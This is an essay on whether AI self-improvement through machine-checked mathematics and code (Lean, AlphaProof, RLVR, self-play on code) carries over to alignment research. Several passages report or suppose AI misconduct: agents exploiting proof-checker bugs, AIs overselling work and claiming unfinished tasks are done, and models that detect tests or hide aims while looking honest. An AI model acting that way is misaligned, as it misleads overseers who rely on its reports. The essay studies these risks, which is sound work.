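# Does self-improvement in mathematics and code carry over to alignment research?

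## Checkable work, uncheckable work, and three meanings of transfer

AI systems have become very strong at mathematics and programming, partly through a procedure that needs little human judgement. A system generates many attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and developers train the system on the attempts that scored well or let it search further from them. Many people hope that AI will also do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of that research has no automatic check, so whether this loop of generating, checking and training can help there depends on what can replace the check.

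The verifier is the part of the loop that scores outputs. It can be any procedure for judging whether an output is correct, such as a program that compares a number with the right answer or a professor marking an essay.

### Verifiers, from the strongest to the weakest

Verifiers differ in how easily a wrong output gets past them, and a proof checker is the hardest to get past. Mathematicians or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified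 the proof as correct. The certificate also depended on experts, who had vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that wording, and several independent checkers went through the proof.

The wording of a formal statement matters because a proof checker confirms only that the proof fits the statement, and a person has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero refutes the claim. The statement still compiles, but it is false and can't be proved. If a mistake instead made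 a theorem trivially easy, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Longer statements are harder to check. A recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

The kernel can also have bugs. In 2026, AI agents turned out to be good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, describes the response, which was to add four more kernels, one with a formal proof that it is consistent. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who oversaw the building of that kernel, recalls the worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being explicitly told to.

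Software has a weaker verifier, the test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It doesn't test inputs that nobody thought of, or anything about the code apart from its behaviour. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were merely untidy, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to criticism, so the figure is better evidence about tests than about what AI can do.

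A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with automatic scoring. Its scores can mislead if the tests are faulty or if the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI cited both problems in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), when it stopped using that standard coding benchmark. It had audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and reported that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a further audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little that an incomplete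 fix passes. Human engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

Where nobody can write a test, developers often use a reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements and scores outputs during training. It can miss whatever its judges missed. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that AI agents trained against the same reward model share its biases. The faults that remain are likely to be hard to spot on a quick reading. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes such faults from experience: AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and report a task as finished when it plainly is not, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

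The remaining option is expert opinion, which is noisy. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. Having more people review the same work reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove errors that the experts share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and asking more of them would not have helped. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to argue that a whole field can share a mistaken judgment until an experiment forces a correction.

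This ranking orders checks by reliability, and the more reliable ones tend to cover fewer kinds of questions. A proof checker cannot assess whether a research plan is sensible, but an expert can at least form an opinion. The maintainers also caught faults that the tests had missed.

### What alignment research consists of

Much of the daily work in alignment research is ordinary machine-learning engineering. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists writing research code, running evaluations, fine-tuning models and reading their transcripts. He reports that over 2025 Anthropic's model, Claude, came to write almost all of the research code, and that decisions based on taste take up a very small share of researchers' time. Those decisions may still determine many of the conclusions.

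How well any of this suits the loop depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, building on a distinction of Leike's, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria on which competent judges agree. Implementing a training method from a written description is crisp, because an engineer can test whether the code computes the right quantities and reproduces a known result. Crisp tasks still contain small judgement calls. A reader's comment under Leike's essay mentions a few that arise whenever a model writes a new codebase, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag.

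A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary of an experiment clear, but a reader who knows the experiment can tell a clear summary from a muddled one, and that judgment is good enough to train on. This affects how to interpret AI systems' current writing skill, which Bowkis and colleagues argue is better explained by direct training on human feedback, or on the model's own criticism, than by spillover from mathematics and code.

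Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise: human judgement about them is systematically wrong, so approval does not indicate correctness. Suppose today's model passes a team's honesty test. The team must decide whether the result is evidence about next year's more capable model. That model might detect that it is being tested, or it might be honest on short questions but misleading in long projects that no one has time to follow. The test is only a measurable proxy for honesty, which nobody can measure directly. To judge how far to trust it, the team must predict the behaviour of a system that does not exist yet. A panel of experts could agree on an answer, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

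In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead sorts the field by how work is evaluated. He separates tasks where success means that a number goes up, empirical research that resembles normal science, and conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. He considers humanity's record of reaching consensus much weaker in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism than in normal science, and he places a good deal of alignment research on the scientific side. The honesty question above involves both kinds of research, because running the test is normal science but deciding what it implies for a different model is partly conceptual.

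### Three questions about transfer

People who ask whether progress in mathematics and code will carry over to alignment research may have different things in mind.

They may mean skill transfer, in which training on checkable tasks makes a model better at tasks that cannot be checked. For example, a company trains a model on proofs and programs, then asks it to design an honesty test, and the design is better than it would have been without that training. Any improvement is a by-product, since no one scored alignment work during training.

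Or they may mean loop transfer, in which researchers run the generate, check and train procedure on alignment problems, with a weaker verifier. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did this with a team of AI agents that proposed training methods, tested them and received a score for each. They chose an outcome-gradable problem, meaning that a fixed metric can score the result regardless of the method used, and they note that most of today's alignment research is not outcome-gradable. Loop transfer does not require skill transfer, because a system with mediocre judgement might find a good method by trying thousands and keeping the one with the best score, provided the score is a valid measure of quality. Skill transfer could also happen in a laboratory that never ran the loop on an alignment problem.

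It is also unclear whether anyone could tell that either had worked. For skill transfer, the problem is nearly circular, because measuring improvement on a task requires a way to evaluate performance on it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine training a model to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing evaluations do not reliably measure honesty, the model could become excellent at predicting their results without getting any better at designing that experiment, and the problem would not show up in its training score.

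Ordinary AI development also has fuzzy tasks, but its mistakes tend to surface. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin observes that a research idea may be hard to judge in isolation, but benchmark scores or profit may later show its worth. Griffin's example is an AI trained to make money, which developers could score on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback at more risk, and an irresponsible company could get some feedback even from the last. The most direct test of alignment would be to give a very capable system the opportunity to do serious harm and see what it does, but no one can safely run that test. Griffin describes the contrast as one between getting what you can measure and getting what you want.

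### Weak-to-strong supervision

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced an experimental design that makes part of the problem measurable by using tasks whose correct answers are known but withheld from the student model. The design represents humans supervising AI more capable than themselves, with a small model in place of the humans. The researchers train this small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labels new examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers train a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its performance, called the ceiling, shows how well the large model can do with full supervision.

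The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak teacher score) / (fully supervised score − weak teacher score)

If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. PGR is 0 if the student only matches the teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. PGR doesn't show the size of the gap. A teacher at 60, a ceiling of 62 and a student at 61.5 also give 0.75, but with this smaller gap, a half-point change in the student's score would move PGR by 0.25.

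A student model can outscore its only teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest this happens because a large model has already picked up most of the relevant knowledge from its general training, so the labels only need to point it to the right task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gain to complementary knowledge. A student that scores 60% can reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher that scores 70%, if the two models tend to have different knowledge.

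In the original experiments, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Results were particularly poor when the student acted as a reward model, the setting closest to how developers train assistants in practice. An extra training term that favoured confident predictions raised recovery on the language tasks to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group that studied the same set-up, found only possible signs that such a term helps consistently.

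PGR also depends on known correct answers, which are needed to set the ceiling and score the student. Nobody will have these answers for work beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues add two reasons why their experiments may be too easy. The large models had learned from human text, which already contains people performing these tasks well, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. A future model may also be better at imitating its human supervisors, including their mistakes, than today's large models are at imitating small ones. A high PGR therefore supports a training method only by analogy, and the analogy needs its own justification.

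Researchers disagree about whether the self-improvement loop can serve alignment research. Some expect gains in checkable domains to carry over. Others think alignment research can be made measurable, at least in large part. A third group proposes stating alignment questions as theorems that a proof checker could settle. A fourth expects weak checking to produce errors that convince reviewers.

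## How systems improve on machine-checked mathematics and code

In formal mathematics, the loop of generating, checking and training can run on millions of problems without a person judging any of the output. OpenAI ran an early version in 2022. Its prover for Lean trained on each new proof it found and so became able to prove harder statements, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in much more detail.

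### How AlphaProof builds a proof

AlphaProof starts with a theorem stated in Lean without a proof. Lean displays the current assumptions and remaining goals. AlphaProof then outputs a tactic, a short command that carries out one step of reasoning, and Lean either rejects the tactic or displays the updated assumptions and goals.

For example, in proving that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n, a good early tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The prover then has to show that p is prime, which is immediate, and that p is larger than n. If p were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore 1, which no prime does. Once nothing is left to prove, Lean's kernel checks the complete proof, and a final test confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

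A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests the tactics. For each state it produces a list of tactics worth trying and an estimate of how many steps remain. The possible sequences are far too numerous to try in full, so a search program builds a tree of them and uses the network's output to choose which branch to extend. In state s it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

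Q is high when few steps seem to remain. π is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, and τ controls how strongly π influences the search. N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the tactic, the sum counts all tries from that state, and c sets the weight of the second term. A tactic that looks good but has rarely been tried gets a bonus, which shrinks as the search tries that tactic more often.

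Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest part counts, so two parts that need three and seven tactics score −7 rather than −10. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

Nobody has to trust the network or the search, because the kernel checks the proofs they produce. De Moura (2025) says the same of Lean's own automation, and adds that users can export a proof and run it through a checker they wrote themselves.

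### Training on accepted proofs

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib. The main loop needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each.

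The translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems right at the first attempt. These errors matter less for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. They become serious when someone wants the answer to the original problem.

One round of the loop goes as follows:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and randomly sets the task of proving it or disproving it.
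2. AlphaProof searches until it finds a proof or a disproof, or until its computing budget runs out.
3. Lean checks the result. The system discards failed attempts and stores the steps of successful ones.
4. The network trains on a mixture of 90% its own stored steps and 10% human steps from Mathlib, and the updated network guides the next searches.

The scheduler also controls the difficulty. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof proves on only some attempts, and it gives a statement a larger search budget after a failure. It lowers the priority of statements that AlphaProof proves every time or keeps failing to prove. As the network improves, it occasionally proves problems that used to be out of reach, and these provide the next training material.

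The main loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) running for 20 days. Translating the problems to supply the loop took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

AlphaProof solved a growing share of held-out problems throughout training. The team had removed training documents that resembled the test problems, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement. AlphaProof also needed less search as training progressed. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 search steps each, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with far more search.

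### Practice on variants of a hard problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. It then writes variants of the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of related statements for a single problem. A copy of the trained network runs the same loop on the variants and the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the training happens after someone has posed the problem.

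They measured how much search and practice each contributed on two sets of held-out problems. One set contained non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and the other contained problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

| Average computing time per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
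| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest budget, a thousand times the 12-hour one, added about 15 percentage points on each set. Results also varied by subject. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Lean checks proofs equally strictly in all three subjects, so checking doesn't explain the gap. The translator may be part of the reason. It translated 81.3% of sample algebra problems correctly but only 33.3% of combinatorics problems, which would have left AlphaProof with fewer faithful combinatorics examples to practise on.

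The AlphaProof team froze the system before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but did not finish translating one combinatorics problem on the first day. Several problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. For each of these, Gemini guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. It disproved 99% of them for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth, which just five human contestants solved.

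AlphaProof proved all three of those problems, each after two to three days of practice on variants. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and the two combinatorics problems went unsolved. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. They had some human help, but in a side experiment the automatic translator also translated the three problems AlphaProof solved correctly, which suggests the experts' translations were not essential for those.

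A year later, general language models reached gold without a proof checker. Scientific American reports that an experimental OpenAI system scored 35 points without tools, in two sessions of four and a half hours, the same time limit contestants have. Three former IMO medallists graded its written proofs.

### Systems that write their own problems

AlphaProof's problems were translated from ones written by people. When the supply of problems is fixed, those left unsolved are eventually mostly too hard to yield any proofs to train on. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) addresses this by using one language model in two roles. As conjecturer, it writes a new statement related to a known theorem, and as prover, it makes many attempts to prove that statement. Lean checks the attempts. The prover trains on the correct proofs, while the conjecturer trains on statements that the prover managed to prove only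 occasionally, so the conjectures get harder as the prover improves. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of translated problems. The previous best result, which used the plain loop without new conjectures, was 13.2%.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to short computer programs. A model writes a small Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output when that part is hidden. For example, a program that reverses a list and drops the first item turns (1, 2, 3) into (2, 1). The model may have to predict that output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the model's answer by running the code.

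Absolute Zero trains a single model both to set puzzles and to solve them. The model earns one reward for solving puzzles and another for setting good ones. If it solves a puzzle in a quarter of its attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It earns nothing for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves. Applied to a coding model with 7 billion parameters, the method raised its average score on coding benchmarks from 56.6 to 61.6, and on mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1. The "zero" means that this last stage of training used no human-written problems, though the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics.

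### Why code is a weaker case than proof

Self-play also works on full-sized software, where the checks are less dependable. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model introduce bugs into working codebases and then repair them. When it introduces a bug, the model must supply tests that pass on the original code and fail on the broken version. When it repairs the bug, it must make those tests pass again. Training updates the model on the results of both tasks. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later documented faulty tests in both benchmarks.

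A wrong program can easily pass its tests. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the largest number in a list, and tests it on (9, 4, 2) and (7, 7, 1). A function that always returns the first item passes both. One more test would catch this mistake, but for most programs, no test suite can come close to covering every input. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs.

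A proof covers every case of the theorem it proves. For the list function, the theorem could be that for every non-empty list, the output is in the list and no item is larger. This is false for a function that always returns the first item, so no search will find a proof. Programmers can prove such theorems about real code. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura describes Lean as a language for writing programs, stating their properties and proving them. But most software has no precise statement of what it should do, and writing one for something like a checkout page would be laborious.

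*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that searches for better programs. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function, which serves as the automatic check and can vary in quality from one problem to another. Gemini models read earlier programs that scored well and propose edits. The system runs and scores the edited programs, then stores the best in a database for use in later prompts. The models' weights stay fixed, so all the improvement comes from search.

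AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the earlier method, from 1969, needs 49. A computer can confirm such a result exactly by checking the algebra. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A simulator scored this rule on past workloads, which gives only an estimate of future performance, and Google confirmed the gain by measuring it after deployment.

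### Does the training add ability?

Many language models learn mathematics and code by a simpler method than AlphaProof's, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, and a program checks the result by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training method in 2025. Training raised the score of its model R1-Zero on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to over 70%, counting one attempt per problem.

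Researchers disagree about what such gains consist of. The training may teach a model to solve problems that it could not solve before. Or it may make the model give more reliably the solutions that it already produced now and then. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

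pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n ≥ k attempts at each problem and count the c correct ones. The estimate for each problem is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They then average these estimates over all problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. For example, a model might solve each of ten problems in 5% of attempts before training, which gives it a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of over 99%. If, after training, it solves six of the problems in half its attempts and never solves the other four, its pass@1 rises to 30% but its pass@100 falls to 60%.

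Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with RLVR outperformed their base models on the first attempt but did worse when both had hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base and trained versions of one model eventually solved the same 19, and only the base version solved any others, with four more. The paper concludes that the training made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training on a stronger model's output did widen that range.

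One reply is that some correct answers are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with enough attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even at large k. However, another language model judged the reasoning, and it can make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the untrained models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning among them.

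Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some of the puzzles, the original model failed every attempt, while the trained one usually succeeded. Training helped most where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics problems, where it was already strong, success over many attempts stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues found.

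A model that has stopped improving under RLVR can also start improving again if the training method changes. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters until more of the same training added nothing. They then let it revise its solutions during training, using written criticism from a second model that had learned to find errors by comparing attempts with reference solutions. The reward still depended only on whether the final answer was correct. After this training, the model's first-attempt success rate without the critic rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on a harder set of problems, each of which the original model had failed in all 32 attempts.

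That experiment shows that the training method caused the first plateau, but not that the model gained new abilities. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will still fail 32 times in a row about 72% of the time, so the original model might have solved many of the hardest problems given a thousand tries.

AlphaProof is better evidence for added ability. Lean checks the whole argument, so guessing cannot explain its success, and early versions could not match later ones even with extra search. But its network started with relatively little exposure to Lean and trained for far longer than the models in most RLVR studies, so it had more room to learn. These results suggest that short training on familiar kinds of problems mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, while long training on unfamiliar kinds can add new solutions.

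In formal mathematics, it matters little in practice whether a model usually finds a proof or only occasionally does, because a system can make a thousand attempts and use a proof checker to find the one that works. Without a checker, nobody can pick out the good attempt, so a model's usefulness depends on the quality of its typical answer.

### The results of 2026 and what produced them

The mathematical results of 2026 came from general language models, and in the cases OpenAI describes, the proofs were translated into Lean after they were found. In February the company tried an internal model on ten research-level problems, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that by August a model had found arguments for ten long-open problems,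 written them up with people, and then translated each one into Lean. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

In its October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or about 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Only 21% of the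 results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Most of the others were general proofs.

Most of these results needed little search by the standards of the field. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service for long reasoning. At least one important result, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, came from some other procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean much more computing. They also note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

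The Navier–Stokes proof of September relied on a very large search. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can. According to Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, which Patel equates to about 4,000 years of one person thinking full time. Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that many agents in parallel are less efficient than one agent with all the context, and that how to run so many together is still poorly understood. OpenAI then took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and verify it, according to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

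The Riemann hypothesis proof of November involved much more human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge, an expert in the field, worked repeatedly with Claude over several months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account, which says that Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then took over much of the invention, and Alpöge recalls being astonished by its suggestions tens of times. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so the proof also drew on another company's AI research. The account comes from a participant who works for Anthropic, and it cannot show whether Claude would have found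 the proof with a less expert partner or alone.

All of these efforts moved quickly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the Riemann proof came exactly six months after OpenAI announced that a language model had, for the first time, resolved a somewhat famous open problem. People have been slower to understand the results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its late-October manuscripts "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

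People outside the companies do not know how much of this progress came from the loop. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced figures for search and described some of the human help, but neither has published how it trained the models involved. The training may have used Lean proofs, as AlphaProof's did, or final answers, or judgements by other models. Larger models or better general training may also account for much of the gain. Outsiders cannot test these possibilities on OpenAI's October model because the company has not released it. Researchers raised this objection in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

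OpenAI did not answer a direct question about its model's training, according to a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that Willison quotes. Buckmaster, who had worked on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge for almost a year, asked whether the model had trained on drafts the two had entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and that he asked again about training and got no answer.

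## The view that gains in checkable domains will carry over

The strongest argument that gains in mathematics and code will carry over to alignment research is that training on checkable tasks makes models better at reasoning, better reasoning lets them do AI research, and alignment research is a branch of AI research. Several people contributed parts of this argument, most of them while discussing how fast AI will improve, with alignment as a secondary topic.

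### From mathematics to AI research

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the first step in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He claimed that reinforcement learning on a widening set of tasks also improves a model at tasks outside the set. The widening matters because a model trained only on competition problems can do well with tricks that suit only those problems. Training on many kinds of task should favour habits that are useful almost everywhere, such as rechecking a step or trying a simpler case first. Amodei still had doubts about tasks whose results nobody can verify.

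In Patel's September interview, Noam Brown, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning models, offered some support for the idea of a general habit. He said that models score higher on basically any reasoning benchmark when they think for longer. They use the time to work through cases, rule out possibilities and build on what they have already found. Patel takes this to mean that a very large run today, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, previews what ordinary models will do in a few years. But benchmarks contain only checkable tasks, so the pattern Brown describes does not resolve Amodei's doubt.

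"Math is a preview of what will happen to AI research," Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's criticism that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs the ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of settled conjectures gives them only part of what they want. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe makes its models cheaper to train or more capable, and can find out by experiment. Trying out thousands of ideas without much theory would therefore be far more useful to the company than to a mathematics department.

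Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already identified its central component, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences of text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel expects AI systems to find many combinations of known ideas that people have missed, because they can work persistently and draw on many neighbouring fields. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

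Extended to alignment, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on checkable tasks builds general habits of reasoning. Amodei defends this premise, with a doubt about unverifiable tasks, and Brown's observation supports it for tasks that have scores.
2. AI research ends in measurable results, so AI systems can improve at it in the way they improved at mathematics. Patel defends this premise.
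3. Alignment research uses mostly the same skills as AI research. The argument assumes this.
4. Therefore, as models get better at AI research, they also get better at alignment research.

The third premise is plausible for the engineering that makes up much of the daily work. It is less plausible for decisions about what the engineering is for, such as choosing an experiment that would reveal whether a model is honest. Lambert (2026) makes a similar distinction about AI research itself in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicting that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier but not to make the models dramatically different in nature, and thinks good ideas will become more valuable relative to good execution. If alignment research goes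 the same way, choosing the right experiments will still be hard even as running them gets easier.

Patel's essay also suggests an argument that does not depend on the third premise. If AI systems that are good at AI research produce models that are better at everything, those models will be better at alignment research too, whatever skills it needs. But before developers could use these more capable models for alignment research, they would have to make them safe enough to use with the alignment methods they already had.

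### Will a capable model also be honest about its research?

A model could be good enough to do alignment research and still report its findings misleadingly. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer addressed this in 2025, arguing that if a model seeks the truth honestly on tasks people can check, it will also do so on tasks they can't, provided it is not badly misaligned to begin with.

Suppose developers ask a model to review a thousand experiments whose flaws they already know, and it reports the flaws honestly, including those in its own work. They then ask it whether a new honesty test will work on next year's model. To mislead them only on the second request, the model would have to recognise that nobody can check its answer and have some reason to treat the two requests differently. A model with no hidden aim has no obvious reason to do so.

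A model with a hidden aim does have a reason, and its record on the thousand experiments could look just as good. The argument therefore depends heavily on Clymer's condition, and confirming that condition is itself a hard-to-supervise task. An honest model can also be wrong, as the physicists who sincerely believed in the aether were.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic

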